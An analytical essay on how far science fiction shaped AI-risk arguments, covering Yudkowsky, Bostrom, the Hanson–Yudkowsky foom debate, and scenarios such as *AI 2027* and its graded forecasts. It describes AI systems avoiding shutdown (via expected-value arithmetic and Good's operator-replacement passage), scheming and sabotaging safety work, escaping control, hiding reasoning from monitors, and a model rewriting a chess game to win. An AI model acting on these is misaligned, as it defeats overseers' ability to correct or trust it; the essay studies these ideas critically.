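Stories about dangerous machines do not explain the founding of the Institute. By 2000 readers had known for decades about HAL, Colossus and Williamson's humanoids. If such stories had led Yudkowsky to found the Institute, its first plan would presumably have been cautious about AI. Instead, he took encouragement from Vinge and treated the frightened public as an obstacle. The stories might still have influenced his later change of mind.

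### What they say about their own reading

Yudkowsky never disowned Vinge, but he has little respect for most fiction about AI. He told Horgan that AI in film is "universally awful", though *Ex Machina* was as close to an exception as one could realistically expect. He also said that non-fiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience. His own use of novels roughly fits this distinction. In *Singularity Fun Theory* he borrowed a character from Egan's *Permutation City* who alters his own mind so that he can enjoy carving table legs for a thousand years. He used this vivid example to ask whether people would have to change themselves in that way to avoid boredom, a question the novel leaves open.

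When Horgan called the Singularity an escapist fantasy, Yudkowsky replied that nobody can forecast facts by "psychoanalyzing people", since some people will be escapist whether or not machines can improve themselves. He was right, and the same objection applies to dismissing AI risk because its early students read science fiction. But in 1998 Yudkowsky himself had thought that his wishes had distorted his conclusions, and a belief that began as a wish needs more checking, even though it can be true.

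Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom "dislikes science fiction", and quotes him as never having been keen on stories that just present "'wow' ideas". Bostrom cares whether anyone can find a sufficient reason to change their estimate of how likely something is. He also complained that "cranks" had traditionally occupied the subject of superintelligence, and gave popular media, science fiction and retired physicists as examples.

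Bostrom's account of his youth also includes a library book, an anthology of nineteenth-century German philosophy that he came across in 1989. He read it in a forest clearing and decided to educate himself. Six years later, he wrote a poem about a general who oversleeps, gallops after his troops, hears a jet pass overhead and realises that he is obsolete and that courage is "no match for machines". Bostrom wrote it a year before he found the Extropians, so he reached the theme of human obsolescence without them. He described the poem as a farewell to an earlier self, which suggests that he was thinking more about his own heroic ideals than about any story.

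Bostrom's dislike of science fiction doesn't prove that he owed nothing to it. He was speaking in 2015, after years of trying to make the subject respectable in universities, so he had an interest in distancing it from fiction. People can also pick up a novelist's ideas without reading the novels. Bostrom spent the late 1990s arguing with Vinge's readers, and with Vinge himself, on a list where everybody knew what the Singularity was. In his own history of transhumanism, he credits Vinge with discussing Good's hypothesis "in a little more detail". His remarks to Khatchadourian are better evidence of his taste than of where the ideas on the list came from.

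Hanson, Sandberg and Goertzel all clearly knew some of the fiction or the people who wrote it. Hanson cited a novel in his paper on uploads and organised the debate about Vinge, Sandberg helped to write a roadmap that praises Egan's stories, and Goertzel described a magazine that mixed science fiction with reality. None of this establishes whether a story led any of them to enter the field. It is also unclear whether a story influenced Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and there is not even a documented link between him and the Extropians.

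## How much the technical arguments owe to fiction, 2001 to 2014

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute to hasten superintelligence, but within a year he was working on how to make it benevolent. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses the name "Friendly AI" for systems that make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people without harming them. The nearly book-length document lists among its references works on evolutionary psychology, a 1946 report on whether nuclear bombs could ignite the atmosphere, and novels about golems and uploaded minds, so readers can check which parts of the reasoning came from stories.

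### From speed to design

In 1998 Yudkowsky expected superintelligences to be ethical of their own accord. By 2001 he held that a complicated trait will not appear in a program unless something puts it there. People are selfish and resentful because these traits helped their ancestors leave descendants. An AI has no such ancestors, so he saw no reason to expect it to be selfish or resentful. But if altruism also depends on complicated mental machinery, an AI will lack that too unless somebody works out how to build it. Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted to transfer the machinery behind his own altruism to an AI.

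He took this principle from evolutionary psychology. It does not depend on frightening stories about machines, many of which contradict it because their machines resent their makers.

In 2001 he still wanted AI to be developed quickly, although he had added safety to the work required. He thought it would be best to create Friendly AI soon after computers became powerful enough, because with far more computing power, less skilled people could build an AI by crude methods or even by accident. He expected safety to take at most a tenth as much programming effort as the rest of the project. He opposed regulation because he thought legislators would choose something like Asimov's laws, and he opposed a ban because it would give the lead to countries and groups that cared less about safety.

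### Why a punched robot might not punch back

Yudkowsky began by asking why people tell the stories they do about AI. In fiction, AIs are usually enemies who might revolt, allies who might betray us or comrades who might stop loving us. He traced all three stories to instincts that humans evolved for dealing with one another, and tried to show that a machine would not have those instincts.

His main example is an AI that somebody punches in the nose. A person would want to hit back without thinking about it. An AI without that instinct would have to work out several things first:

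1. The human hit it on purpose.
2. The human's target was the AI as a whole, and not just its nose.
3. Two parties can be opponents, as in chess, so that whatever one wants is bad for the other.
4. People are less likely to hit someone who they think will hit back.

A young AI that was punched in the nose might decide to stand somewhere else next time, or consider whether the punch was necessary and whether it should punch itself in the nose every so often.

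Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to rebellion. For millions of years, status had helped decide who got food and mates, so humans evolved to resent low status and to try to overthrow the chief. An AI with different origins might still exterminate humanity, but he guaranteed that it would not first make a speech comparing people to dinosaurs, as an AI does in *The Matrix*. A shorter introduction, *What is Friendly AI?*, likens the endless safeguards of popular fiction to charging at a door that seems locked and finding it ajar.

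The argument is good, but it assumes that programmers write the AI's mind more or less from scratch. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about revenge and resentment, so they can pick up human patterns of behaviour that no programmer put there. Yudkowsky allowed for this in a footnote, where he wrote that a fairly stupid AI might get the idea of punching back from its memories of human literature, or might burst into tears and accuse its attacker of not loving it any more. Current systems are more like the AI in that footnote than the one in his main text.

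Even if he was right about rebellion, he had ruled out only one motive for harm. In a statement of its aims, the Singularity Institute dismissed resentful robots as science fiction and said the more plausible danger was an AI indifferent to people, because people need scarce resources to survive.

### "3 Laws Unsafe" and fictional evidence

In July 2004 Twentieth Century Fox released *I, Robot*, a film based on Asimov's stories, and the Institute used it for publicity. The day before the film opened, Tyler Emerson, the Institute's executive director, described a website with articles, weekly polls and a reading list about the problems with the Three Laws (*Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign*, 2004). He called the constraints in the film "extremely dangerous" as an approach to moral AI. According to an earlier notice quoted in the blog post *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), Asimov's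 stories often explored how the laws fail, and the Institute wanted to continue this tradition.

Anyone who came to the subject through the campaign started with robots, laws and a Hollywood plot, which Yudkowsky thought was a bad place to start. According to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*, he used that phrase in a 2003 talk. In his October 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he wrote that when he tried to introduce advanced AI, people brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time.

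His first objection is that authors choose events because they make a good story. He quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humankind suddenly dies out without warning, which may be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots but would not be much fun to watch. Authors also have to commit to details. In Yudkowsky's parody of an honest forecast, the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent. A story can be unlikely even if each of its details is likely. If a plot has ten independent details, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, the whole plot has a chance of about 11 per cent.

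The second objection concerns memory. People know that *The Terminator* is fiction, but its vivid scenes come easily to mind, and they treat them as events that happened once and might happen again. When Yudkowsky suggested building a very intelligent AI, people asked whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in the film, as if it were a historical precedent. He made the same mistake when someone cited a character in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* as evidence about brain implants. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character's condition as though it were real.

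Yudkowsky thought the greatest damage occurs when people use a story as their starting point. He explained this with bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds of a claim. A prediction as detailed as the plot of *The Matrix* might need 100 bits to reach even odds, so it starts at

1 to 2¹⁰⁰.

After 98 bits of evidence, the odds that the claim is true are 1 to 4, and another seven bits raise them to 32 to 1. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to make the claim worth discussing, and people who ask "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" have skipped that step.

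The fallacy can also lead people to dismiss a danger. Someone who thinks AI must be safe because killer robots belong in films is relying on films just as much as someone who is frightened by them. The essay also sets a demanding standard for Yudkowsky himself. If most of the work lies in choosing which possibilities to take seriously, it matters whether his own choice came from a novel.

### What the novels are doing in the references

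One way to measure fiction's influence is to count the novels and stories in a work's references, excluding films, epigraphs and recommended reading. By this count, *Creating Friendly AI* cites six works of fiction among its 20 references, or 30 per cent, the same share as in Vinge's 1993 essay.

Two of the six, Larry Niven's "Death by Ecstasy" and Spider Robinson's *Mindkiller*, supplied the term "wirehead". In both, people wire electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. Yudkowsky borrowed the term from Niven for an AI that starts to value its own measure of success instead of the thing that measure is supposed to track. He did not need the stories to know that this could happen, because about fifteen years earlier part of Lenat's program Eurisko had found a way to assign value to itself.

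Terry Pratchett's *Feet of Clay* supplied two examples of a golem, an artificial servant made of clay, following instructions too literally. Another of the six, Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, is also on a separate list of fiction with relevant plots. In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot", a man tells a robot to get lost, and it hides among others like it.

Egan's *Diaspora* influenced Yudkowsky, who quoted its rule that nobody may interfere with a self-aware citizen without consent, even one who is going mad, and said that the passage had "affected my entire train of thought about the Singularity". He then reprinted it with bracketed questions about how anyone would define self-awareness and consent, and why the citizen had not authorised help in advance. He proposed a similar rule for a Friendly AI, which should prevent involuntary pain, death and alteration, and otherwise try to do what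 people ask. He also imagined a superintelligence called a Sysop that would run all the matter in human space as an operating system runs a computer, and make it physically impossible to harm anyone without their permission.

This is better evidence of borrowing than a citation alone, because Yudkowsky said how the novel affected his thinking and the resemblance is specific. But he borrowed an idea about how a good superintelligence should treat people. Egan's rule gives no reason to think a badly designed one would be dangerous. Yudkowsky also thought most of *Diaspora* was wrong.

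The Institute later gave fiction some credit for the arguments about danger too. lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, listed important early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, from Butler to Vinge. The name belongs to Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Institute at the time. Four of his 13 dated entries begin with a work of fiction:

- *R.U.R.*, for robots that threaten human existence;
- "With Folded Hands", for rules that leave out most of what people value;
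- *Colossus*, for an arms race that ends with a machine in control;
- Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), for a program that protects itself, gathers resources and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret.

Muehlhauser described some of these plots with terms from *Superintelligence* (2014), which Bostrom was still writing. That makes the stories look closer to the later theory than they may have looked to readers when they came out. His timeline records who had an idea first, which does not show that later writers took it from them. His entry for *Colossus* mentions a writer named Cade who argued in his own voice, in the same year, that countries would have to hand over control to machines or submit to countries that had. In a comment under the timeline, Muehlhauser said there had been a remote chance that the old literature held a good idea new to him, and that he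 had found none.

### Four arguments without the stories

One can test whether an argument needs fiction by restating it without any story and looking for a missing premise. This is a better test than counting citations, which cannot show whether the fiction is needed.

**The intelligence explosion.** Good's premises are about machines and design, and none depends on fiction. The mathematician John von Neumann had come close to the idea in 1949, in lectures that Muehlhauser quotes. He thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves, but that above it each might build a more complex one, and the process could become "explosive". The premise that improvements will not soon run out is still doubtful, but researchers can investigate it instead of having to assume it, as a novelist does.

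**Goals and intelligence.** The second argument concludes that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal, a claim that Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis. One of Yudkowsky's examples from 2001 is enough to explain it. A mind that wants a wet sponge puts it in water, and a mind that wants a burnt sponge sets fire to it. Both need to know what water and fire do. The argument runs as follows:

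1. A mind chooses actions by predicting their results and comparing those results with its goal.
2. Greater intelligence makes the predictions more accurate and the plans better.
3. No prediction settles by itself which result the mind should prefer.
4. A mind could therefore become more intelligent and keep the same goal.

Some philosophers would deny the third step, because they think anyone who fully understands a moral truth will want to act on it. If the step holds, the argument shows only that an intelligent mind with a terrible goal is possible, not how likely a particular training method is to produce one. Fiction would not help estimate that likelihood either, since Lem's Golem abandons the goal its makers gave it and Colossus keeps the one it was given.

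**Survival and resources.** Omohundro's 2008 argument that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown rests on ordinary reasoning about means and ends. Yudkowsky had set out that arithmetic in 2001. If a result is worth 14.81 units and some event has an 83 per cent chance of leading to it, the event is worth 12.29 units to a mind that wants the result. Suppose that a traffic controller values smooth traffic at 100. It expects to achieve this with probability 0.9 if it keeps running and 0.2 if somebody switches it off. Staying on is then worth

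(0.9 − 0.2) × 100 = 70,

though nobody told it to value its own survival. In Yudkowsky's own example, a traffic controller wants at least 512 gigabytes of memory because it needs them to model the traffic.

The conclusion holds only if the machine plans ahead, understands that somebody might switch it off, and gives little weight to that person's wishes. If it expects a replacement to succeed with probability 0.95, staying on is worth −5, so it has a reason to step aside.

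lukeprog quotes a passage from 1970 in which Good described how a machine might avoid being switched off. It could recommend older operators who would not worry about losing their jobs, replace them with robots, and have its critics ridiculed and later imprisoned. This was seven years before Ryan's novel. Good explained how the machine could do it but not why it would want to, and the means-and-ends argument supplies the reason.

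**Misstated goals.** Stories contributed more examples to this argument than to the other three. Yudkowsky sorted tales about wishes into two kinds. In "diabolic" tales a resentful spirit twists the wording, and in "golemic" tales a servant misunderstands its master, like Pratchett's golem that polishes dishes until they are as thin as paper. He thought both kinds misled people about AI. People cross the street every day without deciding to pave it over, which shows that a mind can carry out an intention correctly.

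The argument also works without golems. Suppose a traffic controller scores plans only by average speed. Under one plan, cars average 30 miles an hour and nobody dies. Under another, they average 34 and two pedestrians die each day. The controller will choose the second plan unless somebody remembers to subtract more than 2 miles an hour for each death. Yudkowsky gave a similar example and stressed that such a controller would choose the deadlier plan because nothing in its scoring counts deaths as bad, not out of fanaticism.

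This version assumes that people state only part of what they want, that the stated part sometimes conflicts with the rest, and that the machine pursues the stated part hard enough to sacrifice the rest. The first two assumptions also apply to badly written contracts, but the third depends on the machine. Language models usually understand what people mean, which weakens the golemic version, but understanding may not be enough. Before o1-preview rewrote the position in its chess game, it had noted the difference between winning and winning fairly. Yudkowsky's 2001 design separated the ability to learn what people would call friendly from the desire to learn it, and he thought the desire was the problem specific to Friendly AI.

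### One sudden machine

Researchers pictured a single machine that becomes superintelligent almost overnight and pursues one goal with overwhelming power. All four arguments could be sound even if the future looked nothing like this, so a sceptic can accept them and still say that the picture came from fiction.

There is some evidence for this. In *Creating Friendly AI*, the default scenario is one self-improving AI that gains nearly absolute physical power. The first novel on Yudkowsky's list of recommended fiction is Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, "especially noteworthy for the first seven pages", which he had elsewhere described as showing minds that improve their own intelligence. He also listed the clichés of films about AI and marked two as fairly realistic, including one in which a newborn AI takes over the world's computer network in five minutes. In 2007 he criticised the image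 of marching robot armies, but his alternative, a superintelligence "snapping nanotechnological fingers", is just as dramatic. This doesn't prove that the scenario came from novels, but he had certainly encountered it in them, and by his own standard it needed a great deal of other evidence.

Yudkowsky also gave other reasons, including engineering caution. A bridge that can carry tanks can also carry minivans, so an AI that stays friendly with enormous power should also be safe in charge of traffic lights. This reasoning works for a single system, but a world with many AIs raises different problems, such as how they bargain with one another and who is responsible when they conflict. In his own table of assumptions, he treats many AIs with different goals as a harder case than one.

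He also thought a single AI was the most likely outcome. People work in groups partly because nobody can build a bigger human brain, and no one would replace one human worker with ten chimpanzees. If designers can make a mind as large as they like, one big mind might use the same hardware better than ten small ones. A critic can dispute this as a claim about brains and computers.

Robin Hanson began a series of blog posts in November 2008 with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help it to make better tools. It keeps the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and uses "foom" for an AI's very rapid improvement of its own abilities.

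Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse most people had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group could pull away from the rest of the world by improving its own tools, this one had an excellent chance. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that powerful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

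Yudkowsky replied that human brains had taken over the world even though Engelbart had not. He attributed the difference largely to how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability to improve. On this view, Engelbart's tools helped his team work but did not change their brains, whereas an AI that rewrites itself improves the abilities it uses to make further improvements.

Hanson also listed conditions that determine how far a winner gets ahead of its rivals. The lead is larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller when competitors can copy one another, share standards or need one another's products. He pointed out that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while farming and industry left many more winners, mainly because information had begun to leak. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it, suggesting for example that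 an AI that seized the internet's poorly defended computers could then defend them against other AIs. Neither man appealed to a novel in these opening exchanges. Whatever the source of the idea that one machine could suddenly pull ahead, they had turned it into claims about copying, feedback and supply that could be checked against evidence.

K. Eric Drexler had praised *Creating Friendly AI* in a line printed at the front, but in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he argued that AI could instead become superhuman as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited task for whoever asks. Some services would do AI research, so progress could speed up without any single machine that had plans of its own. The obvious reply is that people will pay for a system that takes a vague request and handles everything else, so somebody will assemble one from the services.

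The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence for each side. As Hanson expected, several companies have rival systems of similar ability, and ideas move quickly between them. Progress has been fast, but it has taken years and involved thousands of people, nothing like a takeover in five minutes. Drexler can point out that companies sell these systems as services, which customers mostly use for limited tasks, though the same companies also sell agents that plan and act over many steps. Yudkowsky's side can answer that a single trained model now writes programs, plays chess and drafts contracts, so general ability did not require a separate tool for each job. AI systems also already help develop their successors, which is the feedback Yudkowsky emphasised in 2008. That feedback is still partial and recent, so the close race among companies today is weak evidence about what will happen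 once AI does most of the research.

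## Stories written to argue about AI risk, 1994 to 2026

Yudkowsky published a story about superintelligence seven months after his 2007 essay against treating fiction as evidence, and other people who worried about AI wrote such stories too. This doesn't contradict the essay, because a story can work as a thought experiment. The author chooses some premises, works out what would follow and leaves readers to check the steps, though readers who are enjoying a story seldom do.

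### Goals that a machine achieves completely

Roger Williams wrote his novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994, six years before the Singularity Institute was founded, and put it online in 2002. In the novel, a programmer named Lawrence builds a computer that obeys Asimov's Three Laws. According to TV Tropes, the computer suddenly gains the power to manipulate matter and energy at will, and it moves humanity into an artificial world to keep everyone from harm. The change irritates Caroline, a character who had been dying of cancer.

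Williamson's humanoids protected people by forbidding anything risky, but Prime Intellect can undo any injury, so it lets people do almost anything except die. Lawrence can't order it to reverse the change, because people would start dying again and the First Law outranks the Second. To make such a machine possible, Williams had to assume that the universe is a computer, which the machine learns to reprogram. The argument about the laws doesn't need this assumption, since any machine powerful enough to prevent every death would face the same conflict.

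In an essay published alongside the novel, Williams blames the machine's design, saying that the Three Laws do not separate the short-term goals of a task from "supergoals", which define what the machine is for. He thought this was good enough for a box that only has to pass for human in conversation, but not for "something with godlike power". "Supergoal" and "seed AI", which he also uses, were Yudkowsky's terms. Williams credits that work to others and says it came after he wrote the book. He was therefore explaining his plot with a theory he met later, so the essay is not evidence that the theory came from the plot.

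Williams called the novel a story about people. Its other argument is about boredom. He had sat in casinos with card counters so skilled that they could barely hide their boredom while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour. He concluded that people enjoy a task because completing it changes them, so a machine that solves every problem takes away something they need. This objection would apply even if Lawrence had made no mistake.

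In "Friendship is Optimal", a 2012 novella by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, the machine comes even closer to what its makers intended. It runs an online game based on the children's cartoon *My Little Pony*, and its goal is to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies. It understands those values very well. It uploads people into the game as ponies and makes them happy there, then converts the Earth and much of the universe into computers to run the game. It treats living things elsewhere that do not fit its definition of a human as raw material.

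The machine may not upload anyone without consent, which sounds like a strong safeguard. But it is patient and very persuasive. Suppose that it makes someone an offer every day, and that each offer has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, independently of the others. Over ten years the chance that the person agrees at least once is

1 − 0.999³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 97 per cent.

A rule requiring consent protects people only if something also limits how hard the machine may try to get that consent. Readers disagree about whether the ending is a catastrophe, which helps Iceman's argument. A few careless words in a machine's goal do little damage while it is running a game, but they determine what happens to everyone once it is running the universe.

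### How a machine might win

Yudkowsky's story "That Alien Message" deals with ability. In a world where the average person is about as clever as our university professors, the stars begin to flicker in patterns that come years apart. People work out that they live in a simulation run by beings who think far more slowly than they do and are not very bright. The simulated people have decades to study each signal and plan their reply. Eventually they trick the outsiders into mixing chemicals that build tiny machines, and take over the outside world before its inhabitants understand what is happening.

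The people in the simulation are like Vinge's prisoner, who can think for years while his masters make coffee but learns about the outside world only as fast as they tell him. Yudkowsky answers that a better mind learns more from each observation. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He did not claim that it would already prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's, and it could not, because their predictions near the Earth's surface differ by only about one part in a billion. Thinking can produce the right hypothesis early, but choosing between hypotheses may still take an experiment, which faster thinking does not speed up.

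The story is effective because the reader sides with the AI. Nobody in the simulation hates the outsiders, but hiding from beings who could switch off the universe seems sensible. However, people play the part of the AI, and they have the evolved instincts that Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 an AI would lack. The story therefore illustrates what a fast mind could do, but takes its motive for granted.

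In 2022 the essayist who writes as Gwern Branwen tried to bring such stories closer to actual research with "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World", which links step after step of its plot to published papers on machine learning. The title refers to Clippy, the talking paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office. In the story, an automated experiment at a large technology company produces a program that has read about AIs that seize power to maximise their reward. The program considers the possibility that it is one of them and concludes that acting like one would increase its reward. Researchers have since begun to test whether real models pick up behaviour from stories in this way.

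The links answer the complaint that each step is magic. But a paper showing that a program did something once in a laboratory is evidence that the step is possible, not that it would happen at the right moment, outside the laboratory, after all the earlier steps. A reader who follows twenty links and finds a real paper at each may become more confident than the papers justify.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the institute Yudkowsky founded, put a story in the middle of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable, which reasons in a form that people cannot read. Sable escapes Galvanic's control, works in secret, and spreads an engineered disease that causes cancer, so that people depend on AI for treatment until Sable no longer needs people. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident about the outcome but offer the plot as only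 one of many ways to reach it, just as someone can be sure that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without being able to predict the moves.

The comparison with chess is fair if a superintelligence would be trying to defeat people, as a grandmaster tries to defeat an opponent. Whether it would depends on the arguments about goals in the rest of the book, and Sable's story can't supply them. The plot has no dates and is presented only as an example, so no event could show that it was wrong.

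### A scenario with dates

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, makes predictions that events can prove wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, used to work at OpenAI, and his co-authors include the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next, then discarded it and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people.

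An invented company, OpenBrain, uses each AI to help build the next:

1. In early 2026 Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50 per cent faster.
2. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027.
3. In March 2027, Agent-3 outperforms the best human programmers, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it.
4. By September 2027, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. Its training has rewarded success more reliably than honesty, and it secretly works against the company.

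OpenBrain has put Agent-4 in charge of designing its successor, so Agent-4 has no need to escape as Sable does. It plans to make the successor loyal to itself. Researchers become suspicious when adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves some of their safety work, which suggests that Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to spoil that work. A committee then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

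The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to continue, and Agent-5 gains power by giving officials excellent advice. It eventually kills nearly everyone. AI Futures Project wrote this ending first because it seemed most plausible to the group. The group then wrote a "slowdown" ending in which humans keep control, and warned readers not to take either ending as a recommendation. It published its recommendations separately, including *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 and tentative proposals for regulating AI in the United States the following month.

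When the writing of AI 2027 began, the year in its title was close to Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought the main events as likely as not to have happened. By publication, 2027 was only the authors' most likely single year, and Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best programmers was 2030. If someone gives 2027 a 15 per cent chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is still an 85 per cent chance that the events don't happen then.

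### Grading the forecast

In February 2026, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with events. For each measurable prediction they estimated how fast reality was moving relative to the story, so that 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Their overall figure was about 65 per cent. In AI Futures Project's update of August 2026, it had risen to between 70 and 90 per cent, with about 75 as a working figure. Some of the individual results were:

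| In *AI 2027* | What happened, according to AI Futures Project |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company in 2025 | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it in October 2025 |
| A lead of 3 to 9 months for the top company | 0 to 2 months |
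| China pools its AI research in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| Chinese models about 6 months behind | About 7 months |

The pace figure turns into a date by simple division. The scenario reaches superintelligence in December 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace this would take

32 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 49 months,

which is May 2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, and after allowing for this they put the date at mid-2030.

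The 65 per cent depends on how the authors combined the results. The individual predictions have a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84, but seven of the fifteen concern computing power, so the authors sensibly averaged by category, which lowered the score to between 58 and 66 per cent. The rise to 75 per cent in August does not mean that progress sped up by that much, because they had also dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark results for mid-2025, where the scenario had been much too optimistic.

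AI's contribution to research scored low partly because the authors overestimated how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, later ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The authors lowered their estimate for early 2025, and by the end of that year they thought AI was helping about as much as they had first believed it was at the start. The part of the shortfall that comes from this initial error is weak evidence about how fast AI's contribution was changing.

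Their largest error in August was about how much the public cares about AI. To their credit, they reported that the survey they had chosen as the measure showed no increase. They wondered whether they should have picked another one, since AI seems a much bigger topic than a year before. They may be right, but forecasters choose a measure in advance so that they can't replace it when the result is unfavorable.

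Since August the authors have also made clear that their forecasts assume AI develops as fast as technically possible, so a missed date will not count against them if governments or companies deliberately slow it down. That assumption is reasonable for estimating how much time there is to act, but it will make later dates harder to grade.

The grades also cover the least controversial part of the story. *AI 2027* says that its forecast up to the end of 2026 relied heavily on extending existing trends, and that everything after that was much less certain. A good score on revenue shows that the forecasters understand the industry, but it gives only slight support to the claim that an AI like Agent-4 would scheme against its makers. That claim is what makes the scenario frightening, and nobody can grade it yet. Kokotajlo also forecast the next five years of AI in a 2021 blog post. Astral Codex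 Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists a good deal that he got right, along with what he got wrong, such as expecting a wave of AI propaganda. But other people made forecasts in 2021 that failed and got less attention, so one success is weaker evidence than it looks.

### The price of detail

The main objection to all these scenarios is that every added detail makes a story less likely. A plot with ten independent steps, each 80 per cent likely, has only about an 11 per cent chance of happening. Yet readers tend to find a detailed story more believable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations.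 The average answers were 0.14 per cent for the first question and 0.47 per cent for the second. The second answer should have been no higher, because an invasion followed by a break in relations is only one of the ways a break could happen, but the invasion made a break easier to imagine. *AI 2027* could mislead readers in the same way, since Scott Alexander's job was to rewrite it in an engaging style, which makes the scenario easier to believe but no more likely.

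Lifland accepts the objection. He said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working out specific possibilities in detail is valuable even when each is unlikely.

The figure of 11 per cent also depends on the steps being independent, and in a story they rarely are. An AI that can do most of a company's research is also more likely to be a good hacker and to interest the government. If the first step has an 80 per cent chance and each of the other nine has a 95 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole plot has about a 50 per cent chance.

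Yudkowsky and Soares would add that the outcome matters more than the plot. If ten independent routes each had an 11 per cent chance of ending in the same catastrophe, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 69 per cent. But the routes in these stories are not independent. Nearly all of them need an AI that works against people, and if the chance of that is 20 per cent, adding more plots of this kind cannot raise the total above 20 per cent. Another way for Sable to win therefore doesn't answer a sceptic who doubts that Sable would work against people at all.

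AI Futures Project gives a different reason for including detail. It argues that writing out each step makes the group notice questions it had overlooked, and that much of this value would have been lost if it had only claimed that a superintelligence would find some way to win. In the scenario, for example, OpenBrain lets its AIs reason in long strings of numbers instead of English in March 2027, so researchers can no longer follow their reasoning. The group acknowledges that if AIs are still reasoning in mostly honest English when they take over AI research, people will notice bad intentions much more easily and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic". Someone who reads only that a clever AI would deceive its makers might never learn that the argument depends on this technical choice, or that a company could decide against it.

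To write the race ending, the authors also had to decide how persuasive Agent-5 would be. Many people doubt that a computer could talk anyone into anything, and the authors were unsure themselves. They gave Agent-5 the methods of an ordinary lobbyist and concluded that the plot would still work if it were no more persuasive than one. If they are right, the story does not depend on superhuman persuasion, a premise that sceptics often attack. A reader can test this by looking through the ending for a scene where ordinary lobbying would have failed.

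*AI 2027* invited critics to say where they thought the story first went wrong, and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. One critic replied with a list of opposing forecasts, *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025). According to the list, nothing particularly scary will have happened by the end of 2027, and AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". The word "meaningfully" may make that forecast hard to judge, because AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors.

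## The dispute over the field's debt to science fiction, 2014 to 2026

*AI 2027* is deliberately written as a story and invites criticism. Some critics object to more than the storytelling. They think the worry about superintelligent machines comes from science fiction and deserves less trust for that reason. People tend to mix together at least three claims in this dispute: that the ideas began in fiction, that fiction draws attention to dramatic dangers and away from dull ones, and that the worry benefits the people who sell AI. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the other two.

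### Twenty researchers and their books

For a long time people argued about the field's debt to science fiction without asking AI researchers what they read. Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard asked them, and published the results in 2022 as *What AI researchers read*. McCarty, the editor of the journal that printed the study, repeats their complaint that empirical work had been lacking in his note *AI & SF?* (2022). He also mentions the computer scientist Hector Levesque, who described the aim of AI as getting computers to act like the ones in films. McCarty wonders whether this was a joke, but thinks Levesque meant it.

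Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading and combined the answers with evidence others had already collected. They found six roles for literature. The examples come from Dillon's summary of the study, *Tell me what you read (or watch)...* (2022).

| Role | Example |
|---|---|
| Research focus | Gibson's *Neuromancer* made a team working on networks think about a cooler interface |
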